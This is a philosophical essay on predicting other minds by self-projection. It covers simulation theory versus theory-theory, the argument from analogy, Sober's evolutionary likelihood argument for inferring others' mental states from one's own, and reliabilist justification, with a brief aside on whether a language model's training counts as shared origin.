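# Shared Origin as a Reason to Predict Others from Oneself

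## Predicting others by using one's own mind

People often work out what someone else thinks, wants or will do by asking what they themselves would think, want or do in that person's place. Philosophers and psychologists call this simulation, perspective-taking or empathy, among other names. Another name is self-projection, which means predicting or interpreting another agent by running one's own decision process on their situation and attributing the result to them. A decision process is whatever turns an agent's beliefs, wants and circumstances into choices. The inferrer is the agent making the prediction, and the target is the agent it is about.

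People often defend self-projection as reliable because the inferrer and the target have a shared origin, meaning that the same evolution and a similar upbringing shaped both minds. This defence combines several claims, which are easier to separate once it is clear what self-projection involves.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

Suppose Helen's colleague Marek has just learned that a promotion he wanted went to someone else. She is meeting him this afternoon and wonders how he will take the news. She first imagines that she has spent six years in the department, applied for the post and heard the result this morning. She uses these imagined facts as inputs to her own decision process, without acting on the output. The output is humiliation and a strong wish to look for another job. She then attributes these reactions to Marek, and expects him to be curt at the meeting and to leave by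 the spring.

Simulation theory is the view that people largely understand one another in this way. Stich and Nichols (1992) describe one version in *Folk Psychology* before criticising it. In this version, the mind has a decision-making system that takes in beliefs and desires and normally passes its decisions to the mechanisms that control action. To predict someone else, a person takes the system "off-line" by disconnecting it from those mechanisms, then feeds it pretend beliefs and desires. This lets Helen reach an imagined decision to resign without leaving her desk.

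People can also use their own minds to explain what someone has already done, which Spaulding's handbook chapter *Simulation Theory* distinguishes from predicting what someone will do next. If Marek skips lunch, Helen can look for beliefs and wants that would have made her skip it, and there are usually many. Stich and Nichols report the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that, when nothing known about the other person narrows the options, people assume that person is psychologically like them and pick the beliefs that seem natural. Explanation then relies on likeness both to produce the possible explanations and to choose among them.

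Helen's first step fails if she has the inputs wrong. Perhaps Marek applied only because his manager insisted, and is relieved. Even if she knows this, she might misjudge him, because she has to keep her own ambitions out of the imagined situation. Simulation theorists call this quarantining and expect people to do it badly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). When people fail to quarantine, they make an egocentric error, attributing to the target the state they would be in instead of the state the target is in. Young children make such errors very clearly. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, discusses an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in which a puppet, Maxi, puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds expect Maxi to look in the box, but children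 of three to four point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is.

The second step fails if the two decision processes differ. Marek may have the same information and hopes as Helen but weigh them differently. Some changes of mind also do not involve reasoning, which is why Jane Heal, one of the first defenders of simulation theory, limited it to rational thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates her point with someone who has taken a drug. Predicting the resulting state of mind requires information about the drug, and imagining oneself in the person's place does not help. Helen may have a similar problem predicting Marek if he has not slept for a week.

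Helen can go wrong when reading off the result, since she could mistake her own imagined anger for disappointment and then attribute disappointment to Marek. The last step, attribution, takes her from "I would" to "he will". The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* calls this "transference". Robert Gordon, another early simulation theorist, wanted to do without it. On his account, Helen imagines being Marek, as an actor becomes a character, so nothing remains to transfer. The article replies, and this seems right, that Helen does not literally turn into Marek, and that being in a state in imagination is not yet a belief about him. She still has to assign the state to him, and for that she needs a reason to think that his mind works like hers.

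### Predicting from a theory instead

Alternatively, Helen may believe that people who miss a promotion twice tend to leave, and know that this is Marek's second time. She can then infer that he will probably leave. This is theory-based prediction, in which one predicts others from general knowledge about them, without using one's own decision process as the model.

Theory-theory is the view that people generally understand others by applying knowledge of how minds work. This knowledge is mostly tacit, like the grammar that speakers follow but cannot state. One of its principles might be that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will, other things being equal, decide on that action. Theory-theorists disagree about whether children build up such principles from evidence or are born with the core of them. Stich and Nichols compare using a theory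 and using self-projection to two ways of predicting how a new aircraft will behave. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or observe a model in a wind tunnel, and self-projection is like the second method, with the inferrer's own mind as the model.

A good model reproduces the quirks of the original even if nobody knows about them, whereas a theory that omits those quirks will give wrong predictions. To test which of the two people use to predict behavior, Stich and Nichols looked for quirks of human choice that surprise people, and found several in research that Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross had collected in 1980. Shoppers who examined a row of identical garments strongly preferred the ones on the right, and nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. In an office lottery with $1 tickets, buyers who had been handed a ticket asked an average of $1.96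 to sell it back, while buyers who had picked their own asked an average of $8.67. Stich asked large undergraduate classes what they would do in the lottery, and almost no one foresaw the difference. He and Nichols concluded that people use an incomplete theory to predict themselves and others.

That conclusion is too quick, because a simulation can go wrong through wrong inputs as well as through a decision process that differs from the target's. *Simulation Theory* applies this distinction to a related finding, the endowment effect. People who own a coffee mug ask more for it than people without one think it is worth, and people who don't yet own the mug underestimate the price they will later ask. When people predict themselves, the decision process is the same, so the error must come from the inputs. Nichols, Stich and Alan Leslie thought it implausible that anyone would get the inputs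 wrong in such a transparent situation. But research by George Loewenstein and others found many cases in which a person's current situation limits what they can imagine about a different one. Someone who has never owned the mug may be unable to fully imagine what it is like to give it up.

These experiments therefore do not show which method people use. But if people did use self-projection, the results bear on the defence from shared origin by showing that a similar decision process is not enough for accurate prediction. No two people could share more of their origin than a person shares with herself a few minutes later, yet the predictions were still inaccurate.

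Few researchers now defend either theory in a pure form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a consensus that simulation and theorising are both important, but no agreement on what role each one plays. Helen might well work out what she would do and then correct the answer using what she knows about Marek.

### Does simulation collapse into theory?

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether simulating someone was a different method from using a theory about them. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, was a person who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind. What the person imagines the bridge doing depends on how much physics they know. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. In that case, simulating someone would just mean using a theory about them.

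Goldman answered in 1989, in a passage that Davies quotes at length, by distinguishing two kinds of simulation. A theory-driven simulation, such as the imaginary bridge, is only as good as the theory behind it. A process-driven simulation needs no theory, but the process that drives it must be "the same as (or relevantly similar to)" the process that drives the target, and the two must start from the same or relevantly similar states. Simulating another human being may meet the first condition, but imagining the bridge does not, because nothing in a human head works like steel cable in a gale.

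Helen's prediction is f(x′), where f is her decision process and x′ is her picture of Marek's situation and state of mind. Marek's reaction is g(x), where g is his decision process and x is his actual situation and state of mind. If f and g are the same and x′ equals x, her prediction must be right. If they are only close, it will often be right, but a small difference in either the process or the inputs could reverse the answer when Marek is almost evenly split between staying and leaving. "Relevantly similar" therefore has to mean similar in whatever would change this particular decision, and two people can be similar enough for one question but not for another.

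Frank Jackson revived the objection in 1999. If simulation works only between similar minds, Helen must assume that Marek is similar to her, and that assumption comes from a general principle about human psychology, which is a piece of theory. One reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that the two minds must be similar, but Helen doesn't have to believe that they are. Similarly, salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows about that structure. This reply is a good account of how self-projection can succeed, but it leaves open whether Helen is justified in trusting the result.

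Spaulding makes the similarity condition more demanding: a prediction counts as simulation only if its success depends on a real, fairly detailed likeness between the predictor's mental process and the other person's. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 gets the same answer as a person who does, but by a different route, and the person's way of adding plays no part in the calculator's success. Spaulding argues that such loose matching should not count as simulation, since a theory can achieve it too. For example, someone may reason from general knowledge that a friend will come to Friday's party, and happen to go through the same considerations as the friend.

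### The argument from analogy

Simulation theory describes how people form beliefs about other minds but doesn't address whether those beliefs are justified. The traditional starting point for that question is the argument from analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces to an 1865 statement by John Stuart Mill. Mill asked how he could know that the walking and speaking figures around him had feelings. He answered that they had bodies like his and showed the outward signs that he knew feelings caused in his own case, so he inferred that feelings caused those signs in them too.

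The best-known objection is that the argument generalises from one case. I have observed the link between feeling and behaviour only in myself, and Pritchard says nobody can legitimately draw a conclusion about many cases from a single, apparently unrepresentative one. Benham quotes John Dupré's harsher view that an induction from one person to billions is "hardly deserving of the title 'argument.'"

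A. J. Ayer's defence was that one's own life supplies many instances in many different settings. But these instances all come from one person, and measuring one person's height a thousand times gives a very precise figure for that person but almost no information about how much heights vary. Frank Jackson and Alec Hyslop argued that a single case is enough if it establishes a real connection between mental states and behaviour. Hyslop later warned against arguing from like effects to like causes, because the same behaviour could have quite different internal causes. It is safer to argue from like causes to like effects. If certain physical states of my body cause my feelings, similar states in another body should cause similar feelings. This argument depends on how similar the bodies are in the relevant respects, and the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober has looked to common ancestry for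 evidence about that.

Mill wanted to know whether other people have minds at all, whereas Helen assumes that Marek has one and wants to know what he thinks and feels. The one-case objection is, if anything, a more serious problem for her, because one can be confident that every colleague has feelings about a missed promotion and still have no idea whether those feelings are the same as one's own.

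### Reliability, and a new kind of inferrer

Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, offers a way to justify self-projection without first defending the argument from analogy. The process need not be infallible, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) the share of true beliefs should be well above one half. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and hasty generalisation do not. The modern version comes from Goldman, who also defended simulation theory. His *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) left it open whether a person with a justified belief can say what justifies it, so Helen would not need an argument about human similarity, only a method that usually works. Where a process starts from other beliefs, as self-projection starts from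 beliefs about the target's situation, those beliefs must be justified too. Critics have raised several objections to reliabilism, but the claim that self-projection is justified because it is reliable fits naturally within it.

Shared origin, in the broad sense of a common cause that shaped both inferrer and target, can come from teaching as well as biology, and perhaps also from the training of an AI system. A language model is a program that receives text and estimates what is likely to come next. In pretraining, its developers run it over enormous amounts of mostly human writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it predicts the next piece of text better. In post-training, they shape its conduct with examples of good answers, ratings of its responses and rewards for completing tasks. Such a model shares no ancestors with its users and had no childhood, but human writing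 has shaped nearly everything it does. If that is enough shared origin, the defence might extend to a model's predictions about people, provided it makes them by self-projection.

### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the defence runs as follows.

1. A common origin makes the decision processes of inferrer and target alike.
2. When their decision processes are alike, self-projection gives accurate predictions.
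3. Because its predictions are accurate, self-projection justifies the beliefs it produces.
4. Self-projection can therefore reveal what the target wants, as well as what the target will do.

Each step can be tested separately. The first is a claim about causes, and evidence from biology, psychology or the study of trained models could count against it. The second can be false even if the first is true, for example if Helen's mind works like Marek's but she has misjudged his situation. A critic of reliabilism could accept that the predictions are accurate and still reject the third. The fourth goes beyond the other three, because Helen might correctly predict that Marek will resign but be wrong about whether he wants to.

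## What common ancestry shows about another mind

In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Elliott Sober (2000) works out what must be true for a common origin to make one mind evidence about another. He starts from the objection that the argument from analogy generalizes from a single case. In his view, a lifetime of one's own experiences does not remove this objection.

He compares the two minds to two urns full of coloured balls in unknown proportions. Suppose a ball drawn from the first urn is green. Whether this is evidence about the second urn depends on how strongly their contents are correlated. If the contents are independent, even a thousand balls from the first urn are no evidence about the second. But if the same supplier filled both urns from one large bin, a single green ball makes it somewhat more likely that the second contains plenty of green. A sceptic who denies that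 Helen's reactions are any guide to Marek's is therefore making a factual claim that the two are independent, which needs as much support as the claim that they are correlated.

The correlation also differs from trait to trait. Sober thinks he can sensibly infer that other people have navels because he has one, but that it would be silly to infer that they own purple bow ties because he does. Thirst usually explains why he drinks, and presumably why others do. A craving for spicy food explains why he walks down State Street at lunchtime, but he would be foolish to assume that it explains why everyone else is walking there. These inferences all have the same form, so whether one is good must depend on something outside the inference.

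Sober took his answer from a dispute in the 1960s between the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel held that, without special information, a black raven must support the generalisation that all ravens are black. Good replied that an observation supports a hypothesis only given other background assumptions. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Sober's "Evolution and the problem of other minds"* (2003) gives a version of his counterexample. Suppose the world contains either 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds, or 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking a black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black. Sober draws the same lesson for minds. If Helen feels humiliated by a setback, that alone gives her no reason to think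 that Marek does. She also needs some assumption that connects the two.

### What one's own case adds

Suppose that people who miss a promotion often go quiet for a few days, some because they feel humiliated and others because they are calmly planning their next move. In Sober's notation, going quiet is the behaviour B, humiliation is the mental state M, and planning is A, a rival mechanism that also produces B. Marek has gone quiet, and Helen knows that when she goes quiet, it is because she feels humiliated.

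The absolute question is whether the evidence justifies concluding that Marek has M and not A. The incremental question is whether Helen's having M adds to the case for Marek's having it, beyond what his conduct and circumstances already indicate.

Sober regards the incremental question as the core of the problem of other minds. Psychologists infer mental states from behaviour without consulting their own, and he sees no special reason to doubt that they can. If such third-person evidence already shows that Marek has M, adding a fact about Helen could hardly undermine that conclusion. Whether or not the evidence shows this, the incremental question of whether the fact about Helen makes it more probable that Marek has M remains open. A yes to that question also requires less, since a fact can make M more probable and still leave it improbable.

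### One evolutionary change or two

Comparative psychologists ask the incremental question about whole species. Humans comfort their young because they feel empathy, and chimpanzees comfort their young too. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) uses this case to illustrate a 1991 argument by the primatologist Frans de Waal. De Waal thought the human case supports attributing empathy to chimpanzees, and he borrowed his reasoning from how biologists reconstruct family trees.

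Biologists who use cladistic parsimony prefer the evolutionary tree that requires the fewest changes to produce the traits of living species. Sparrows and robins have wings, and crocodiles do not. If the ancestor of all three was wingless, a tree that groups the two birds together requires only one change, the appearance of wings in the birds' common ancestor. Parsimony favours this tree over one that groups robins with crocodiles, which requires at least two changes.

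Once biologists have an evolutionary tree, they can use parsimony, the preference for the hypothesis that requires the fewest changes, to infer traits they have not observed. Suppose two related species share a behaviour, B. The first produces it by mechanism M, and the second may use either M or a different mechanism, A. Their remote ancestor lacked the behaviour and both mechanisms. If both species have M, it could have arisen once, before the lineages split, and been inherited by both. If the second species has A, then M and A must have arisen separately, which requires at least two changes. The hypothesis that both species have M is therefore more parsimonious. Under that hypothesis, M can be a homology, a likeness between two lineages that both inherited from a common ancestor.

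The argument depends on what the remote ancestor was like. If the ancestor already had A, the two hypotheses tie because each requires only one change. M could have replaced A before the split, or after it in the first lineage alone.

The argument from parsimony also depends on a shared behaviour that needs explaining. Humans have beliefs about the world and beliefs about other beings' beliefs. Suppose we ask whether chimpanzees also have the second kind, without considering their behaviour. Each kind must have evolved at least once whatever the answer, so parsimony again favours neither answer. It favours the human-like answer only if chimpanzees do something that requires more than beliefs about the world. They must then have some mechanism for doing it, and the most parsimonious assumption is that they have the human one.

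De Waal's conclusion conflicts with Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Many psychologists have read the canon as a principle of simplicity, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes Morgan's warning that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Morgan thought the simplest view of animals was that they are just like people, and he wanted the canon to restrain that habit of thought. Sober objected in 2000 that such a rule reduces only one kind of error. Researchers who follow it will less often credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but more often deny it one it has.

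Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, adds that researchers can stay neutral when the evidence does not decide between a higher and a lower explanation. He also points out that measures of simplicity can conflict. An explanation with fewer evolutionary changes may involve more sophisticated thinking, and one with less sophisticated thinking may require more assumptions about what the animal has learned. A general appeal to simplicity therefore cannot decide between them, so de Waal needs a specific reason to think that an explanation with fewer evolutionary changes is more likely to be true.

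### From counting changes to likelihood

Sober thinks parsimony matters in these problems only to the extent that it reflects likelihood, in the statistician R. A. Fisher's technical sense. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the observations if the hypothesis is true. This differs from the probability of the hypothesis given the observations. For example, three heads in a row are certain if a coin has two heads and have a one-in-eight chance if it is fair, so the result favours the two-headed hypothesis. But someone who took the coin from an ordinary purse should still think it is probably fair.

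In Sober's problem, the observation is that Self (the inferrer) has M. The rival hypotheses are that Other (the target) has M and that Other has A. He shows that the observation favours the first hypothesis, which means that

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A),

provided that three assumptions hold:

- **Heritability.** A descendant is more likely to have M if its ancestor had M than if its ancestor lacked it.
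- **Chance.** All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so no trait is certain to persist or to change.
- **Screening-off.** Once two lineages have split from their most recent common ancestor, they evolve independently of each other.

The proof is essentially one that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave in 1956 for his principle of the common cause.

Heritability is a weaker assumption than it sounds. In Sober's sense, M is heritable if descendants of ancestors with M are more likely to have it than descendants of ancestors without it. Suppose that lineages with M lose it 60 per cent of the time, and that lineages without M acquire it 10 per cent of the time. M is then heritable, because 40 per cent is more than 10, even though most descendants of an ancestor with M lack it. Heritability also differs from genetic determination. Genes determine whether a person is male or female,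 but the trait is not heritable, because sons and daughters alike have one male and one female parent.

Screening-off has exceptions, since one lineage's evolution can alter the conditions in which another evolves. Sober thinks biologists can usually relax the assumption without changing the direction of the result. When the assumption holds, Self's having M is evidence about Other only because it is evidence about their common ancestor. Someone who already knew for certain which mechanism the ancestor had would therefore learn nothing about Other by looking at Self.

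### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the common ancestor had M or A with equal probability, and that each of the two lineages switches to the other mechanism with probability e. If Other has M, Self has M only if neither lineage switched or both did, so the probability that Self has M is (1 − e)² + e². If Other has A, Self has M only if exactly one lineage switched, so the probability is 2e(1 − e).

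| Chance of a switch, e | Pr(Self has M, given that Other has M) | Pr(Self has M, given that Other has A) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | about 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | about 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At e = 0.5, the descendants are equally likely to have either mechanism whatever the ancestor had, so heritability has failed and Self's state is no evidence about Other's. The evidence becomes weak well before that point, because the mechanism can switch between the ancestor and Self or between the ancestor and Other. If a mechanism persists in 70 per cent of lineages, Self is only 1.4 times as likely to have M if Other has M as if Other has A.

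Even so, the evidence does not require change to be rare. Sober (2022), in *Philosophy in Science*, describes a similar misunderstanding about family trees. In 1973 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proved that the most parsimonious tree has the highest likelihood if evolutionary change is very improbable, and many biologists concluded that parsimony assumes that change is rare. In 1997 Tuffley and Steel showed that rare change is not necessary for this match between parsimony and likelihood, by deriving it from a very different model in which the probability of change can be large.

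### Close relatives and distant ones

De Waal added that the inference from humans to another species is strongest when the two are closely related. Counting changes cannot account for this, because the count is one change against two however long ago the lineages split. Sober accounts for it with likelihood, using path coefficients that measure how strongly the trait at one end of a branch correlates with the trait at the other. Multiplying the coefficients along the path that joins two species gives the correlation between them.

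Suppose X and Y are close relatives and Z is a more distant one. Let a and b be the coefficients for the branches from the common ancestor of X and Y to X and to Y, respectively. Let c be the coefficient for the branch between that ancestor and an older one shared with Z, and let d be the coefficient for the branch from the older ancestor to Z. The correlation between X and Y is ab, and the correlation between X and Z is acd, so X is better evidence about Y than about Z only if b is greater than cd.

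In the worked example, the path coefficient for each lineage is 1 − 2e. At e = 0.1 this is 0.8, so the correlation between the two close relatives is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If Z's lineage split off twice as long ago and traits change at the same rate everywhere, the path to Z is twice as long, so the correlation falls to about 0.41 and the likelihood ratio falls from 4.6 to 2.4.

De Waal's point holds whenever rates of change are uniform in this way, but it can fail when they are not, because closeness of kin is then a less reliable guide to how much the trait has changed. If the trait changed unusually fast in Y's lineage, b could drop below cd, and X would be better evidence about its distant relative than about its close one.

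### Behaviour that evolved twice, and different machinery

The parsimony argument fails if the shared behaviour evolved separately in the two lineages. Suppose that Self and Other both show B but that many of the species between them on the tree do not. The simplest history may then be that B arose twice. Each origin needs its own mechanism, so assuming that both have M is no simpler than assuming that they have different mechanisms. Some ants capture and exploit workers from other colonies. Biologists call this slave-making, but it is not homologous to human slavery, so parsimony gives no reason to attribute human motives to the ants. Sober counts this in favour of his account, which can explain why some comparisons between people and animals are implausible.

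Convergence is a similarity that evolved separately in different lineages, usually because they faced the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives a possible example. Western scrub jays hide food in many places and remember what they hid, where and when, so they avoid returning for worms that will have rotted. Cuttlefish also appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. The two lineages separated more than 550 million years ago, so if both animals have this kind of memory, it probably evolved independently because both faced similar problems in finding food.

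Two animals can perform alike because they face the same demand, but that gives no reason to think they work alike. The wings of bats, birds and insects all produce lift, yet a bat's wing consists of extended fingers, a bird's of a modified forelimb, and an insect's of outgrowths from its outer skeleton. If two different processes produce a behaviour equally well, selection for that behaviour would explain why both lineages show it, but would not favour one process over the other in either lineage. Self-projection requires both animals to use the same process, and similar performance in familiar circumstances is weaker evidence of this than inheritance from a common ancestor would be.

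Researchers disagree about how often animal minds have converged. *Evolution cannot explain how minds work* criticises the widespread belief that common descent implies cognitive closeness, and cites studies of birds which suggest that convergence may be the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Griffiths has argued that convergence is harder to establish than homology. Researchers who claim convergence must identify the problem that each lineage was solving, and they usually know little about the constraints on how those animals developed. Each behaviour needs its own evidence beyond the family tree.

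The argument also loses its force if Self and Other turn out to have different physical mechanisms. Suppose Self has M because of brain state P1, while Other has a different brain state, P2, which could be a basis for either M or A. If their ancestor had neither brain state, at least two physical changes must have happened, whichever mental state Other has. Any mental difference results from those changes and doesn't count as an additional one, so the two hypotheses are equally parsimonious. The discovery removes the parsimony-based reason for preferring M, but it is not evidence that Other has A.

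Only relevant differences in the machinery have this effect, and Sober offers no general test of relevance. Any two human brains differ in many details, most of which presumably don't affect whether a setback causes humiliation. The same difficulty arises for Goldman, who holds that simulation succeeds only if the two processes are relevantly similar.

### Common causes other than descent

The likelihood argument requires a correlation between Self and Other, and shared ancestors are only one possible source of it. Reichenbach held that when two things are correlated, either one causes the other or both have a common cause. Quantum mechanics appears to supply exceptions, but Sober considers the principle reasonable for correlations between minds. He lists several common causes besides the transmission of genes:

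- Parents teach their children. A child is more likely to speak Korean if the parents do, although no gene is responsible.
- A mother can pass on immunity in her breast milk, which involves neither genes nor learning.
- Students who resemble their teacher will also resemble one another, even if they have no family connection.
- People who live in the same place meet the same conditions. If influenza is spreading through one town and not another, one resident's flu is evidence that a neighbour has it too.

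Sober says that some explanations of why minds are alike are more plausible than others. Considering these explanations widens the question from whether two minds share ancestors to which causes have acted on both.

The wider question suits Helen's case better. She and Marek share remote ancestors with every other human being, which supports attributing to him what nearly everyone has, such as thirst and the capacity for pain. But people differ in how they react to a missed promotion. If Helen already knew that 40 per cent of people in Marek's position feel humiliated, her own humiliation would add almost nothing to that figure, for the same reason that Self is uninformative once the ancestor is known. Her own case would help only if she and Marek had something more particular in common, such as a close family tie, the same training, or six years under the same head of department.

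Sober suspects that extrapolating from oneself to another being has no justification if the two share no common cause. This would apply to intelligent beings that evolved independently on another planet and, he thinks, arguably to computers. People could still attribute mental states to such beings, but only from third-person evidence of their behaviour.

### How strong and how probable

Sober's inequality gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength. The result of the worked example depended entirely on e, which nobody has measured for humiliation. To find out how heritable M is, researchers must first judge, at least tentatively, which individuals have M and which have A, and they cannot do this by assuming that everyone is like them. Studying the behaviour is not enough, because B and M can each be heritable without the other being heritable. Estimates of the correlation therefore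 depend on some earlier success in inferring mental states from third-person evidence. Sober accepts this, since the incremental question allows Helen to start with some knowledge of other people's minds.

The probability that Other has M also remains open. Suppose that, judging by Marek's conduct alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that he is humiliated and a 90 per cent chance that he is planning his next move. With a likelihood ratio of 4.6, Helen's own humiliation raises the chance that he is humiliated to about 34 per cent. This is a large increase, but he is still more likely to be planning. A further question is whether Helen must know any of this to be justified in her belief.

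Sober (2018) argues in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* that de Waal overlooked this difference. Sober agrees that the human-like hypothesis about chimpanzees is more parsimonious, but he calls dubious de Waal's claim that this is enough to make it more probable than its rival. His objection leaves intact the more modest claim that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too. Even that claim depends on how the trait evolved, because Sober describes assumptions under which separate causes would have a higher likelihood than a common cause.

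### Did the human lineage add something new?

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) reject the appeal to biological parsimony when it is applied to the ability to think about other minds. Some bats navigate by echolocation and their closest living relatives do not, so close relatives can differ greatly in ability. Since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, the human lineage has acquired a new pelvis, a brain three times the size, and language. Povinelli and Vonk would not be surprised if the human mind had changed too.

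Rapid change in the human lineage means a low value for the path coefficient a, which appears in every correlation between humans and another species. This would weaken inferences from humans to all other animals, including chimpanzees, but not from Helen to Marek, because they both inherited any change that happened before their own lineages separated.

Povinelli and Vonk also offer an alternative, the reinterpretation hypothesis. On this account, the common ancestor could already sort behaviour into categories and predict what would follow. A chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair, for instance, can recognise a threat and expect a charge. Humans inherited the same ability and later added a second system that explains behaviour in terms of mental states. The two species would then behave alike in many situations, although only humans would be thinking about minds.

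In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for hidden food. The subordinate was more likely to approach the food if the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it. The subordinate may have understood that the dominant did not know where the food was. Povinelli and Vonk argue that it could also have behaved this way if it had learned only that dominants go after food they have been facing. They argue that further controls of this kind cannot show which explanation is right, because every cue to what the dominant knows is also a cue to what it will do.

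Here the ancestor already had A, and Sober notes in a footnote that parsimony then gives a tie. The reinterpretation hypothesis is therefore consistent with his theorem but not with the history that de Waal's argument assumes. To decide between the two histories, we need a behaviour that the older system could not produce. Povinelli and Vonk propose a test that relies on self-projection. A chimpanzee would first wear each of two differently coloured buckets, one that blocks all light and one that it can see through. Without ever having watched anyone else behave with such a bucket on, it would then meet two people, one wearing each kind, and could beg from either. If it chose the person who could see, it could only have based the choice on its own experience.

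Sober has moved somewhat closer to Morgan. In 2000 he thought that Morgan's evolutionary argument for the canon did not work. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) find it a good argument, given Morgan's assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On these assumptions, behaviour that the lower faculty can fully explain is no evidence that the higher one evolved. Clatterbuck and Sober say that defending the canon is not their main aim, but their reasoning fits the reinterpretation hypothesis well.

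### Traits that come in degrees, and traits that may not be traits

So far M has been something that an individual either has or lacks. In *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, Helgeson (2014) shows that Sober's likelihood method relies heavily on such simple cases. Helgeson examines the reverse inference, from the similarity of two species to their common ancestry. If a trait has only two possible values, a match between the species always favours common ancestry, however fast the trait evolves. But most traits have many possible values, and whether a match then favours common ancestry depends on details that are hard to justify.

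One of his examples is a bone that measures 1 cm in one species and 4 cm in another. If the possible lengths run from 1 to 10 cm, and the lineages have had a moderate amount of time to change, the difference is almost no evidence for or against common ancestry. With a range of 1 to 5 cm it favours separate ancestry, and with a range of 1 to 15 cm it favours common ancestry. The choice of range seems arbitrary, since some possible lengths may never have evolved. The result also depends on the probability of change along each lineage.

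Helen and Marek undoubtedly share ancestors, so this exact problem does not arise for them. But humiliation comes in degrees, and Helen wants to know whether Marek is upset enough to resign. Sober's inequality compares M with A, so it does not establish how much her own severe humiliation favours severe over mild humiliation in him. Establishing that would require assumptions about the range of possible reactions and how easily they vary.

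A more basic doubt concerns what M is. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), argue that comparative psychologists have taken categories such as planning and self-control from everyday talk about people. Researchers lack agreed criteria for deciding which animals have them, and may be wrong to treat them as separate from how different bodies sense and move. If "planning" does not name something that a lineage can gain, lose or pass on, there are no definite evolutionary changes to count. The objection is most serious for comparisons between distant species. It is weaker for comparisons between two people, because they have the same general kind of body and senses, and everyday psychological terms were made to describe people.

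The MIT OpenCourseWare handout makes a related complaint that Sober's paper is not very clear about what B and M are. It suggests reading M as a lasting trait, such as the capacity to feel pain, rather than a passing state, such as being in pain. On that reading, common ancestry could give Helen evidence that Marek can feel humiliated, and perhaps that he is prone to it. Whether he is humiliated this afternoon also depends on what he has heard about the promotion and how much he wanted it.

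## When likeness is enough to justify the prediction

Suppose Helen's decision process is so like Marek's that her predictions about him usually come true. Sober left open whether she is justified in believing them. One person's state of mind can be good evidence about another's even if neither person knows it is. Externalists about justification think this can be enough to justify her predictions. Internalists think Helen must also have access to a reason for trusting them.

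### Pure and hybrid simulation

Deonna and Nanay argue in *Simulation vs. Theory-Theory* that the dispute between simulation theory and theory-theory is largely about justification. On their definition, Helen simulates Marek only if imagining his situation is her reason for attributing a state of mind to him. If she imagines his humiliation, but her only reason for believing he feels humiliated is that his sister told her, she has not simulated him.

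In pure simulation, imagining justifies the attribution without any psychological theory. Deonna and Nanay compare this with perception. On a reliabilist view, seeing a tree justifies believing that it is there because vision is reliable, even if the viewer has no theory of vision. Imagination is not reliable in general, since someone who pictures a future grandchild's face will probably get it wrong. But imagining oneself in another person's situation may reliably indicate that person's state of mind if the two minds are similar enough. Helen doesn't need to have a view about whether they are.

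In hybrid simulation, Helen's imagining justifies the attribution only with the help of a theory, for example that people in the same position tend to react alike. Deonna and Nanay require only that she have some general representation, perhaps an unconscious one, of which kinds of imagining go with which kinds of attribution. This differs from the common view that people sometimes simulate, sometimes theorise and often mix the two, because here the simulation gives her no reason for the attribution without the theory.

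Two people could imagine the same things and reach the same prediction even if only one of them has a theory that others are like them. Suppose a child correctly guesses that a friend will be sad about a broken toy, but has no general idea, conscious or not, about whether children are alike. A defender of pure simulation can say that the child's belief is justified, while a defender of the hybrid account must either deny this or argue that the child does have a tacit theory.

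Which account someone can accept depends on their epistemology. Someone who thinks that nothing is justified without some theory has to reject pure simulation and choose between the hybrid account and theory-theory. A reliabilist can accept pure simulation, but then has to ask whether one person's psychology is a good guide to another's. Deonna and Nanay add that, conversely, anyone who finds it plausible that imagining alone can justify an attribution is committed to some version of reliabilism. Psychological experiments could show what Helen does when she predicts Marek, but they could not settle by themselves whether it justifies her belief.

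### Is an unaware inferrer only lucky?

Roush (2016), in *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds*, applies Goldman's reliabilism to simulation. On this view, if people turn beliefs and desires into decisions similarly enough that self-projection is usually right, every belief a person forms by self-projection is justified, including the occasional false one.

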